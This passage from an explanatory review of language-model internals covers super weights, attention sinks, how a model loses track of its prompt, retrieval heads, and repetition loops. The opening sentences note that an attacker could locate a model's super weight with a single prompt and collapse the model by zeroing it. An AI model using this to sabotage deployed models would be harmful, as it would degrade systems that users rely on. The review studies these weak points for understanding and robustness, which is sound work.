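A random fault is unlikely to hit one particular weight among billions, but an attacker could find that weight by running a single prompt and looking for the layer where both the input and the output of the MLP's last matrix spike. The effect also depends on whether the weight is increased or decreased. Yu and colleagues found that enlarging a super weight by a factor of up to 3 could raise accuracy slightly. This makes sense if one entry already dominates the first token's vector, because making that entry larger barely changes the vector after rescaling.

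An independent researcher repeated the experiment on a laptop with OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights. Zeroing the weight that connects neuron 1710 in layer 1 to entry 1764 of the residual stream raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884.3. Given "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean. The ocean. The ocean. the. the..." Its answer about the capital of Canada ended by repeating the word "of".

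To repair the damage, the researcher froze the model and trained corrections to the row of weights that the MLP in layer 1 uses to write to entry 1764. The training target was the original model's output probabilities. After 400 steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, which undid 92.7 percent of the damage as measured by the log probability of the text. The repaired model correctly placed Tokyo in Japan, and its example outputs no longer contained loops.

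The corrections formed a vector almost three times as long as the original row and pointing in a largely different direction, so they did not simply restore the missing weight. Keeping only the 16 largest corrections made the result much worse. Training and testing both used text from the same Wikipedia collection, so the recovery may be smaller on other text.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed how fragile OLMo-1B is. Zeroing both of its known super weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Four other models also collapsed when the researchers zeroed the weights at the positions published by Yu and colleagues. Removing the two largest weights in the relevant matrices of five more models had no effect, but those models may still have super weights, because size alone does not identify one.

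### Did the damage run through attention?

The OLMo-1B experiment did not measure attention, so the weight's link to the attention sink is inferred from similar weights in Llama and Mistral. The researcher guessed instead that the weight supports concepts related to the sea. A direct test would measure entry 1764 of the first token's vector, and the attention that token receives, in the original, damaged and repaired models. The repair may have rebuilt the large number using other neurons in layer 1, since it could adjust every weight that layer's MLP uses to write to the entry.

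Yu and colleagues came closer to a test in Llama 7B. After zeroing the super weight, they put the missing large number back into the residual stream at the layer where it first appears. This recovered only about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so most of the loss must have come from other effects of zeroing the weight. Zeroing it also made common words and punctuation more likely. The model's probability of "the" roughly doubled, and that of a comma rose about tenfold. This shift could help explain strings of "the" and "of" even if attention did not change.

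Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, provide further evidence that losing the sink is not always disastrous. When they removed the special token that normally starts each text, the share of heads in Mistral 7B v0.3 that gave the first position more than 30 percent of their attention fell from 87 to 2 percent, yet the model predicted the text slightly better. Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing the super weight of Mistral 7B v0.1 lowered its score on a science test to the level of guessing. Together, these results suggest that the super weight does more than maintain the sink, but they do not establish it, because the model versions differ and Peng and colleagues used passages of at most 64 tokens.

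Repetition loops can also follow the loss of a large value that is not specific to the first token. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that does not generate text strictly from left to right, one entry of the internal vectors is very large at every position. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing this entry made the model repeat tokens regardless of the prompt.

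### A needed token, but expendable heads

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, found that the heads that attend most to the first token can be removed with little loss of accuracy, even though losing the token itself can ruin a model. They removed heads one at a time from three models, and those with the strongest sinks consistently made little difference to accuracy on a test of general knowledge. They then removed the strongest sink heads together, leaving the first and last layers untouched. Cutting 12.5 percent of heads this way lowered average accuracy on eight tests from 64.8 to 64.1 percent in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9 to 64.3 percent in Qwen3-4B.

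The volume-control formula explains why both findings can be true. If a head gives the first token 95 percent of its attention, deleting the head removes an output that was already down to 5 percent of its full strength. If the first token is deleted instead, softmax spreads the freed attention over the other tokens, which multiplies their shares by 20 and brings the head's output up to full strength. Peng and colleagues found first-token shares above 30 percent in about 94 percent of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B, so deleting the first token would strengthen the output of nearly every head at once.

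Some sink heads do affect a model's output, however. In Qwen3-4B, the same pruning that barely affected the eight tests cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.1 to 31.7 percent. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy fell much less, from 71.5 to 66.7 percent. Removing a quarter of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Sok and colleagues chose the heads by their attention at the first step of answering general-knowledge questions, and a head that contributes little at that step may still be needed in the middle of a calculation.

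### Competing explanations of the sink

Researchers disagree about whether softmax causes attention sinks. In the surplus-attention account it does, because attention shares must add up to 1. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues instead that sinks result from one early layer amplifying the first token until its vector is almost the same for every input. Li and colleagues trace sinks to an earlier cause, the averaging that every token except the first undergoes.

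These accounts partly answer different questions. Surplus attention explains why a sink is useful, while averaging and amplification explain why it settles on the first token. But experiments with newly trained models show that neither softmax nor a huge vector is the whole cause. In models with 152 million weights, Li and colleagues suppressed sinks by replacing softmax with a function whose shares need not add up to 1. They also suppressed them by keeping softmax and rescaling each head's output. Sun and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion weights, and one that used a different kind of normalization formed strong sinks on the first token without any huge values.

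The best-supported explanation is that attention sinks let a head turn down its output when it has no gate for doing so. Sun and colleagues gave each head an explicit gate that could turn its output down depending on the current token's vector. Their measure of sink strength fell from 46.0 to 6.4 percent, without worsening perplexity. With a fixed gate setting, it was still 41.3 percent. The gate's effect therefore seems to depend on being able to silence a head for some tokens and not others.

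Training on short stretches of text also contributes to attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding context, the sink measure fell to 13.0 percent. They suggest that sinks let heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also describes a rival view, in which the sink stores information that later layers collect. That view would not fit a token whose value is close to zero.

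### Do designs without sinks remove the weak point?

Several designs reduce the attention sink or provide a substitute for it. One uses explicit gates, which also cut the largest value in the residual stream from 3,818 to about 200. Such a model may depend less on any single weight, since no neuron has to produce a value thousands of times larger than usual. Another design adds a constant to the softmax denominator, so the attention on real tokens can add up to less than 1. MIT Han Lab reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models include a sink mechanism.

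Removing the sink does not necessarily remove the huge value, though. In the model that Sun and colleagues trained only on longer contexts, the sink weakened while the largest value grew tenfold, to 38,470. An extra normalization step reduced the largest value to 520 but left the sink almost as strong as before. Anyone assessing a new design for this kind of fragility would therefore have to check the sink and the large values separately.

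Removing sinks does not clearly improve performance either. Peng and colleagues developed two training methods that make the sink form earlier, and the resulting models did about as well as models with gates. Li and colleagues' rescaled heads improved prediction slightly, but only in their small models.

The evidence that sink-free designs protect against damaged weights is still indirect. Sun and colleagues measured attention, large values and perplexity in their redesigned models, but did not zero or flip individual weights. Gates also add weights that can themselves be damaged. If a gate's output is limited to between 0 and 1, as is common, a fault in one head's gate can at most block that head's output or let it all through, which should be less harmful than disturbing the first token's key throughout the model. A fair test would remove the most influential weight from models that differ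 only in whether they have gates, and compare how much each one degrades.

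## How a model loses the question it was asked

A question's influence also fades in models with intact weights, so the normal rate of fading is the baseline for judging a model that seems to have forgotten its prompt.

### Fading in an undamaged model

For heads that divide their attention unequally, Xiang proves a limit similar to the equal-attention share given earlier, $P/(P+t)$ for a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ more. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. Each token's exponential is then between $e^{-B}$ and $e^{B}$, so no single token out of $n$ can receive a share above $e^{2B}/n$. Adding up the prompt's tokens gives

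$$\text{prompt's share} \le \frac{P\,e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

For a 20-token question and scores between −1 and 1, the question can receive at most about 7.4 percent of the attention after 1,980 tokens of answer, compared with 1 percent under equal attention. Both figures fall roughly as $1/t$ once the answer is much longer than the question. *LaPA²* (2025) calls this effect attention dilution and reports that a curve of the form $C/(t+D)$, with constants $C$ and $D$, closely fits models' attention to a fixed stretch at the start of a text.

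The limit depends on the scores being bounded. Most current models bound them through normalization, which fixes the length of the vectors that enter the query and key matrices. The proof doesn't cover models that scale up their scores as the text grows, subtract a penalty that grows with distance, or let each token attend only to a sliding window of recent text. Xiang extends the result from attention shares to the model's internal vectors by also assuming that these vectors never come close to zero before normalization, because rescaling a near-zero vector could magnify a tiny difference.

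In trained models, the limit is too loose to predict anything at practical lengths. In the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small research model, the gap between a token's highest and lowest scores was typically 17 or 18, so the exponential factor exceeds 10 million.

Xiang therefore measured the fading by comparing two prompts as described earlier. The difference between the model's internal vectors shrank approximately as $t^{-\alpha}$. An $\alpha$ of 1 corresponds to pure dilution. In trained Pythia-160m, $\alpha$ was 0.97 in layer 1 and about 0.6 in the deeper layers. With an $\alpha$ of 0.65, the difference falls to 22 percent of its size when the text grows tenfold. Two unrelated sentences faded at almost the same rate as two sentences that differed by a single word.

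### Relay through later tokens

The prompt fades more slowly in deeper layers partly because later tokens pass its content on, which Xiang calls relay. In the first layer, an answer token can get information from the question only by attending to the question itself. In the next layer, it can also attend to earlier answer tokens that already carry some of that information.

Suppose attention is equal and the answer's token $j$ carries an amount $P/(P+j)$ of information about the prompt. In the next layer, token $t$ collects from the answer so far

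$$\frac{1}{P+t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{P+j} \;\approx\; \frac{P}{P+t}\,\ln\frac{P+t}{P}$$

With a 20-token question and 1,000 tokens of answer, the question's direct share is 2.0 percent, and relay adds 7.7 percent. Each further layer can add another logarithmic factor. Xiang's theorem limits the difference after $L$ layers to a constant times $P(L+\ln t)^{L-1}/t$. Relay can slow the question's fading considerably, but it cannot stop the fading for a fixed text.

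In every layer of untrained Pythia-160m after the first, relay accounted for 73 to 97 percent of the difference that remained late in the text. Training weakened relay within about the first billion tokens, so the trained model forgets faster than the untrained one. Relay still accounted for roughly half of the late difference in the trained model's deeper layers, but that estimate is unreliable because the direct and relayed parts partly cancelled each other.

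The generated text can also preserve traces of the prompt. Xiang let two small models write freely and trained a classifier to tell from a short stretch of the output which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer tell apart prompts that differed in a detail, wording or genre. It could still tell apart prompts in different languages in 81 percent of cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84 percent for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test used only three scenes, but it shows why a reply in French is weak evidence that an instruction to write French still has any direct effect, since the model may simply be continuing its own French.

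### Boosting attention to the prompt

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang counteracted it in trained Pythia-160m without changing any weights. Xiang added $s \ln(n/P)$ to the attention scores of every prompt token except the first, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the context and $P$ is the number in the prompt. If attention were spread equally, a 20-token prompt in a 2,000-token context would receive 1 percent of it. The boost would raise that share to about 9 percent at $s = 0.5$ and to about half at $s = 1$. As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the text after the prompt.

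| Strength $s$ | $\alpha$ in layer 11, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | $\alpha$ in layer 11, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 0.59 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Lowering $\alpha$ to about 0.5 raised perplexity by 2.6 percent with the prompt boost and by 10.3 percent with the placebo. The placebo had some effect because the tokens it boosted came straight after the prompt and already carried information about it. The 2.6 percent figure may overstate the harm from the prompt boost, since the test text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to the prompts, so extra attention to them could only make predictions worse.

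The experiment supports dilution as the cause of gradual forgetting in this model. A stronger correction, tuned separately for each head, stopped the fading completely but raised perplexity by at least 140 percent, so the corrected model no longer worked normally.

Boosting also changed what models wrote. When told to answer only in French, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct stayed in French for all 2,048 tokens in 31 percent of samples without a boost and in 94 percent with a boost of $s = 0.5$. In a larger version of the model, boosting raised the share of outputs that discussed the instruction itself in their second half from 19 percent to between 56 and 69 percent. A constant boost of the same average strength worked about as well as one that grew with the text.

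### Heads that fetch information from the prompt

A small number of heads do much of the copying from the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) named them retrieval heads in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text, and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the model produced that token while the head gave it more attention than any other. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden sentence that it copied.

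Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues disabled the top 50, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluently, but one recommended going to the beach. With fewer heads disabled, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. When models with no heads disabled made up an answer, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink.

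Two studies also compared retrieval heads with random ones. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from books. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested whether models could retrieve a record by its place in a sequence.

| Study | Model | Heads disabled | Accuracy without retrieval heads | Accuracy without random heads |
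|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayram | OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 0% | 100% |
| Bayram | Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 58% | 100% |
| *Targeted Retrieval* | Qwen | 128 | 10.9% | 98.1% |
| *Targeted Retrieval* | Gemma | 8 | 44.7% | 87.9% |

However, disabling random heads is not always a harmless comparison. *HeadMem* (2026) describes a test in which disabling 16 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B did more damage than disabling 20 of 23 random sets of the same size. The five most harmful random sets were the only ones that included one of two critical heads. Disabling one of these heads alone lowered the score from 82.5 by 17 points, and disabling the other alone lowered it by 10. Six other heads from the random sets each lowered it by at most 0.8 points when disabled. A study that tried only one or two random sets could easily have missed this.

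The heads involved also change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that Llama-3.1-8B used about 13 retrieval heads per token on average, but 238 of its 1,024 heads served as retrieval heads at some point. They ran each step once to see which heads were copying the next token, then disabled those heads and ran the step again. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero as the number of disabled heads reached 20. Disabling the same number of heads from a fixed list reduced accuracy less. The method favors the heads chosen at each step, because it picks those about to supply the token being tested. Even so, it shows that someone who inspects only a fixed list of retrieval heads could miss the one that failed.

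The list of retrieval heads also depends on how researchers compile it. Bayram compared two ways of identifying these heads in Qwen2.5-7B, and the resulting sets overlapped by only 22 percent.

Losing these heads matters most when a model needs to look something up in its context. Wu and colleagues found that disabling them in a Mistral model hurt its step-by-step reasoning but hardly affected answers it gave directly, presumably from knowledge stored in its weights. A model with damaged retrieval heads might therefore still name Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* but fail to find a name in a document it has been given.

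### Three ways a weight change could cause forgetting

A weight change can suddenly reduce the question's share of attention, which dilution reduces gradually as the text grows. If that share is already small, lowering the question's score by 3, as in the earlier example, has roughly the same effect as making the text 20 times longer. The change could lower the question's scores or raise those of competing tokens. It could also leave the shares unchanged but corrupt the information that the head carries.

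The evidence that lowering the question's scores causes forgetting is indirect. Bayram came closest to testing this directly, by interfering with the rotation that encodes how far apart two tokens are. Different entries of the query and key rotate at different speeds, and the slow ones remain useful over long distances. Setting the 32 slowest of 128 entries to zero in 30 retrieval heads of OLMo-2-7B cut recall of the passphrase from 100 to 18 percent, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98 percent.

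Bayram made these changes while the model was running, without changing the stored weights. Zeroing the matching columns of the query matrices should have the same effect on the scores, but this is an inference. The experiment measured recall of a hidden passphrase, so it does not show that the model lost track of the question.

Two more results suggest that such damage could be hard to notice. Zeroing 16 slow entries in the same heads lowered recall to 88.5 percent but raised perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.9 percent, so a general quality check might not reveal the damage. Bayram also zeroed 16 entries in one head at a time, and this had no measurable effect on recall for any of the 30 heads tested. A small fault in one query matrix may therefore go unnoticed unless it affects an unusually important head, like the two in Llama-3.1-8B, or makes a weight enormous.

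The evidence is stronger for forgetting caused by a competitor's higher scores. It comes from the GPT-J edit by Wang and colleagues described earlier, which drew too much attention to the Eiffel Tower. On questions about other properties of an edited subject, such as the tower's color, the model gave the planted answer an average probability of 48.4 percent and the correct one 3.3 percent.

Restoring the original attention shares made the wrong answer less likely and raised the probability of the correct one, by 29 percent of its previous value in one test and more than sevenfold in another. This is good evidence that, in this case, the weight change led to the wrong answer by changing attention. The model forgot only part of the prompt, since it lost the part of the question that asked about color but its answer still depended on the mention of the Eiffel Tower.

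A model can also lose track of its prompt when a weight change blocks the information its attention heads pass on. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) zeroed the parts of the output matrices that belong to 40 retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Changing a head's output matrix does not change that head's own attention shares.

When asked to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Bio-technology, the model with its retrieval heads disabled described the city of Chengdu as a major chemical hub and shortened the company's address. With the same number of other heads disabled, it described the company and gave its address correctly. Ma and Okazaki write that the model "loses track of what it is supposed to maintain". In another example, the model ignored the requested answer format whichever set of heads was disabled, so not every such error can be attributed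 to retrieval heads.

They published these answers as examples and did not report how often each kind of error occurred. They also did not measure attention shares in later layers, which may have shifted because the input to those layers had changed. The edit was large, zeroing about 21 million weights (128 entries per head, with vectors of 4,096 entries). Disabling more than 60 heads made the model's score on a mathematics test collapse. Disabling too many led to incoherent repetition, so damage to the same heads can cause a model either to lose the question or to repeat itself.

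None of these experiments shows that a single flipped bit can alter attention and thereby make a model forget the question. This is plausible, because one bit can change attention scores a lot, but it is still an inference.

### The swap test

A swap test puts a number on the earlier idea of changing the question to see whether it still matters. The tester keeps all the later text the same and compares the model's probabilities for the next token. If the model gives token $v$ a probability of $p(v)$ after one question and $p'(v)$ after the other, a suitable measure is the total variation distance:

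$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - p'(v)|$$

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no token is possible under both. Xiang proves that, under the conditions given earlier, it also shrinks roughly as $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors.

In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the test. They had Llama-3.1-8B write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and recorded how much the probability of each token changed. Replacing the request for a poem with a request to rate one changed the probabilities by 0.034 on average, while rewording the original request changed them by 0.010. The reworded prompt served as a control, which helps show how much of the 0.034 came from the change of task.

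The effect of changing the task faded as the poem went on. In the fitted curve, the decaying part of the effect halves about every 84 tokens. Changing the task also had a larger effect than changing the wording in four other models, but in two of them, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the two effects did not close over the 100 tokens tested.

The result depends on where in the text the tester measures the distance. Just before the name in "The author was Charles Darwin", a sound model's prediction should depend strongly on the question. After "Charles", a sound model may expect "Darwin" whichever question came before, so a distance near zero there would be little evidence of damage. It also helps to run the same pair of questions on a trusted copy of the model and compare the distances. A large distance does not mean that the answers are right, since a damaged model could write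 different nonsense for each question.

A small calculation shows why attention shares can't replace this test. Suppose "The author was" follows either "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" or "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", and the next token can only be "Charles" or "William". The head's contribution to the log odds of the right name (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the wrong name's) is 12 times the question's attention share. In the last row, the words "The author was" also carry information about the question from earlier layers, which adds 2.5 to the log odds.

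| | Question's share | "Charles" after the Darwin question | "Charles" after the *Hamlet* question | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact head | 24.5% | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0.90 |
| Question's score lowered by 3 | 1.6% | 54.8% | 45.2% | 0.10 |
| Question's value erased | 24.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Score lowered, but later tokens relay the question | 1.6% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0.87 |

Erasing the question's value leaves the head's attention looking normal, but the question no longer has any effect. With relay, the attention share is as low as in the second row, but the model still answers both questions correctly.

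An instruction can affect an answer even if the answer tokens give it no attention, so zero attention would not prove forgetting. *CASE* (2026) considers a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and sets the instruction's attention score to minus infinity for every answer token, in every head and layer. The answer tokens then can't draw on the instruction directly, but they can still depend on it through the reasoning tokens, which were able to attend to it. In measurements of Pythia-160m throughout its training, Xiang found that attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only for a short period. Before that, the prediction missed information relayed through other tokens, and afterward attention sinks distorted it.

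## How a model falls into a repetition loop

A looping model uses its context heavily, but mostly the part it has just written, whereas a model that forgets its prompt makes too little use of its context. Each copy of a phrase makes the next copy more likely, even if the model's weights are undamaged. A weight change can therefore cause a loop just by making the first few copies more likely or by strengthening this existing feedback.

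### How copying feeds itself

Much of the feedback comes from induction heads, which raise the probability of whatever token followed an earlier copy of the current one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this mechanism takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer records in each token's vector which token came just before it. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with those records and reads from the token whose record matches.

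A model can loop on the answer "Charles Darwin wrote the book." If it writes this sentence and then starts another with "Charles", the induction head attends to the earlier "Darwin", which stores the information that "Charles" came before it, and makes "Darwin" more likely to come next. The head then does the same for "wrote", "the" and "book". It can't yet use this mechanism to start a new copy after the first one, because the text doesn't show what follows the final period. By the end of the second copy, "Charles" has followed that period once, so the head can also lead the model from the end of one copy to the start of the next.

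*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) found signs of this delay in Pythia-1.4B. When the model began repeating itself after ordinary text, two attention heads that favored the repeated tokens became abruptly stronger once the context held two copies of them.

A small calculation shows why more copies strengthen the pull. Suppose the context holds $n$ copies of a sentence of $L$ tokens, plus $K$ other tokens. One token in each copy matches, and the head gives it a score $m$ points above all the others. The matching tokens' combined share of attention is

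$$\frac{n\,e^{m}}{n\,e^{m} + n(L-1) + K}$$

With a six-token sentence, 100 other tokens and a score advantage of 3, the shares are:

| Copies | All matching tokens | Each matching token | The 100 other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 13.4% | 66.6% |
| 5 | 44.6% | 8.9% | 44.4% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 3.3% | 16.6% |

The matching tokens' combined share of attention levels off at 80 percent because each new copy also adds five tokens that don't match. The loop also reduces the head's attention to the question, which is among the 100 other tokens. Changing a query or key matrix could speed this up by raising the score advantage. If the advantage were 5 instead of 3, the matching token would receive 59 percent of the attention after a single copy.

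In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) measured a similar pattern by repeating one word up to 30 times. In the models that generate text from left to right, each copy's share of attention fell while the total for the repeated block grew. The effect on the word's probability depended on position. Directly after the block, the probability climbed and leveled off by about 20 copies. In a new sentence after the block, extra copies eventually made the word less likely. In Qwen2.5-14B, its probability there fell from 22.3 percent after three copies to 6.5 percent after 30. The feedback favors continuing the pattern, so a model that starts a different sentence has a fair chance of escaping the loop.

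In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated whole sentences up to 100 times in the input of a model they had trained on Wikipedia text. After one earlier copy, more than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising with further copies until they levelled off, as they did for the cemetery sentence earlier. This happened even with strings of random words, but faster with sentences that were more probable to begin with, which are the kind a program produces when it always takes the most probable token.

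Induction heads also help models recognize patterns. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a few of these heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32 percent, to near chance.

### Why early loops are easier to escape

Suppose the chance that the model writes another full copy rises with each round, as in the table below. The figures are assumptions, chosen to resemble the rise and ceiling that Xu and colleagues found.

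| Copies so far | Chance of another copy | Chance of escape this round | Answers still looping, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 30 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 18 |
| 3 | 85% | 15% | 15 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 15 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 14 |

If the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, 70 of 100 answers escape the loop in the first round, and 14 are still repeating after the fifth. If the chance of another copy stays at 99 percent, the model will add an average of 99 more copies, or about 600 tokens, to each of those 14 answers before the loop ends.

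A program that always picks the most probable token may never leave a repetition loop. If repeating a sentence has a 30 percent chance and every alternative is less likely, the program repeats the sentence in all 100 answers. Each repetition makes another more likely, so all 100 answers loop.

Many programs use a compromise called top-p sampling. The program adds tokens to a list, from most to least probable, until their probabilities total at least a limit such as 90 percent, then picks at random from the list. This helps early on, when several continuations are plausible. But if the model has a 99 percent chance of copying the whole repeated passage, each token in the copy has a probability of at least 99 percent. That token reaches the 90 percent limit alone, so the program can't pick any other.

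Mahaut and Franzon tested top-p sampling on prompts containing different numbers of copies of a text. It was much less effective at breaking the loop when the prompt already held several copies. With few copies and a top-p limit below 50 percent, nearly all outputs still repeated something, but often not the original text, so a model can leave one loop and fall into another.

Starting the answer again may work better. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a rule that stops a looping answer and draws a new one from the same model, which removes the accumulated copies from the context. Raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the tokens, also reduces looping, but *Circular Reasoning* reports that loops of repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.0. A long run of one word in the prompt can instead cause the drift into unrelated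 text that Yona and colleagues traced.

### What starts a loop

The feedback starts with a first copy, which a model may produce because it can't distinguish which useful step comes next. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* considers training text that restates a known fact with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the right next step, which differs from case to case. A model that can't distinguish $n$ such steps learns to give each one a probability of $(1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and five possible steps, each step gets 14 percent and restating the fact gets 30 percent. Restating is then the model's most probable choice, even though the training text takes a useful step 70 percent of the time.

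Tests on contest mathematics support this account. When the models always chose the most probable token, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4 percent. In one case, the larger model made progress when it continued the small model's text from just before the final loop, so the text alone did not force the loop. Damage that makes a model's internal vectors less distinct might also make useful steps hard to tell apart, but these experiments studied imperfect training and did not test damaged weights.

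Models can also start to loop internally before they repeat any exact text. In a 14-billion-weight reasoning model, *Circular Reasoning* found a phase in which the wording still varied but the sentences returned to the same few groups of internal vectors. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually common just before the loop and received more attention, which the paper treats as a key driver. However, a larger group of tokens tends to draw more total attention anyway, so this comparison doesn't show that a change in attention came first.

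Researchers also disagree about how much the training text matters. In an earlier experiment, GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetition. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, instead compared models that were already trained. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token, given only the last two. In Pythia-160m, 43 percent of the runs ended with the model repeating a single token. In GPT-Neo 125M, a model of similar size trained on the same text collection, only 5 percent did.

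Larger GPT-Neo models reached a line break in more than half of the runs, much like the Pythia models, but did not stay there. Something other than training text and size must explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't show what. The result applies only to very short text, because the self-repeating tokens disappeared in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens.

### Clearing the copies from the KV cache

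*LoopGuard* attributes lasting loops to a subset of heads that lock onto a short stretch of recent output. Its explanation starts from the rotation that encodes position, which makes an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens. If the text repeats every $P$ tokens, queries and keys nearly repeat as well, so

$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

Each head then reads from the same place in the previous copy on every repetition, and the KV cache keeps the old copies available. This argument assumes that the text already repeats, so it explains why a loop lasts but not why it starts.

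The researchers tested two small models on prompts designed to cause loops. In one set, the model had to extract structured data from long, noisy news articles. In the other, it had to keep correcting and expanding a draft. The program always chose the most probable token and stopped after 2,500 tokens. An output counted as a loop if at most 20 percent of its tokens were distinct, it compressed to at most 12 percent of its original size, and it was at least 2,480 tokens long.

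LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for little variety, high compressibility and a streak of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated stretch from the KV cache without changing the model's weights. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of older text and some recent text without the copies.

| Prompts | Model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
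|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data | Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Structured data | Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated revision | Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision | Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

H2O had the highest loop rate in the table, though the effect is small. It saves memory by keeping the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop tend to be the copies, and this may explain the result. StreamingLLM, which chooses tokens by position rather than attention, also looped more often than the full cache.

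Timing mattered more. Pruning the cache throughout the answer still left a loop rate of 79.8 percent, and relying on confident predictions alone left 35.4 percent. The complete method didn't appear to harm normal use. It scored 53.6 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, compared with 50.5 for the full cache.

These results are good evidence that the cached copies sustain the loop. They are weaker evidence that a few locked heads are responsible, because deleting the copies hides them from every head at once, and the main results are loop rates, not measurements of individual heads. Most outputs needed three to five deletions, evidently because the models tended to start repeating again. Deleting the copies therefore did not remove whatever started the loop.

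### Repetition neurons

Some MLP neurons also become more active when a model repeats itself. Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four models. They compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons were clearly more active after it began, and the most responsive ones grew more active as the repetition continued. Most of these neurons were in the last layer, with a smaller cluster in the middle of the network.

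To test whether these neurons contribute to repetition, Hiraoka and Inui set the neurons' activity to zero from the point where a text began to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive outputs by up to 25 percent, or 35 percent with the best settings. Silencing random neurons reduced it by less. Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30 percent of repetition to these neurons, which leaves most of it unexplained.

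Raising the neurons' activity in texts that had not been repetitive also made many of those texts begin to repeat. Raising the activity of random neurons caused a good deal of repetition as well, which suggests a general disturbance can also start a loop. In one example about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then copied text from before the intervention. Only attention can bring in earlier text, so the neurons must have acted together with attention heads.

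*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested how both components affect Llama 3.1 8B's ability to recognize patterns such as "XHXH" after seeing ten labeled examples. Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the last layers lowered the share of patterns the model recognized by roughly 40 to 70 percentage points, and disabling the top 3 percent of induction heads lowered it by 50 to 77 points. Disabling both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of five tasks. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which push the model to continue it.

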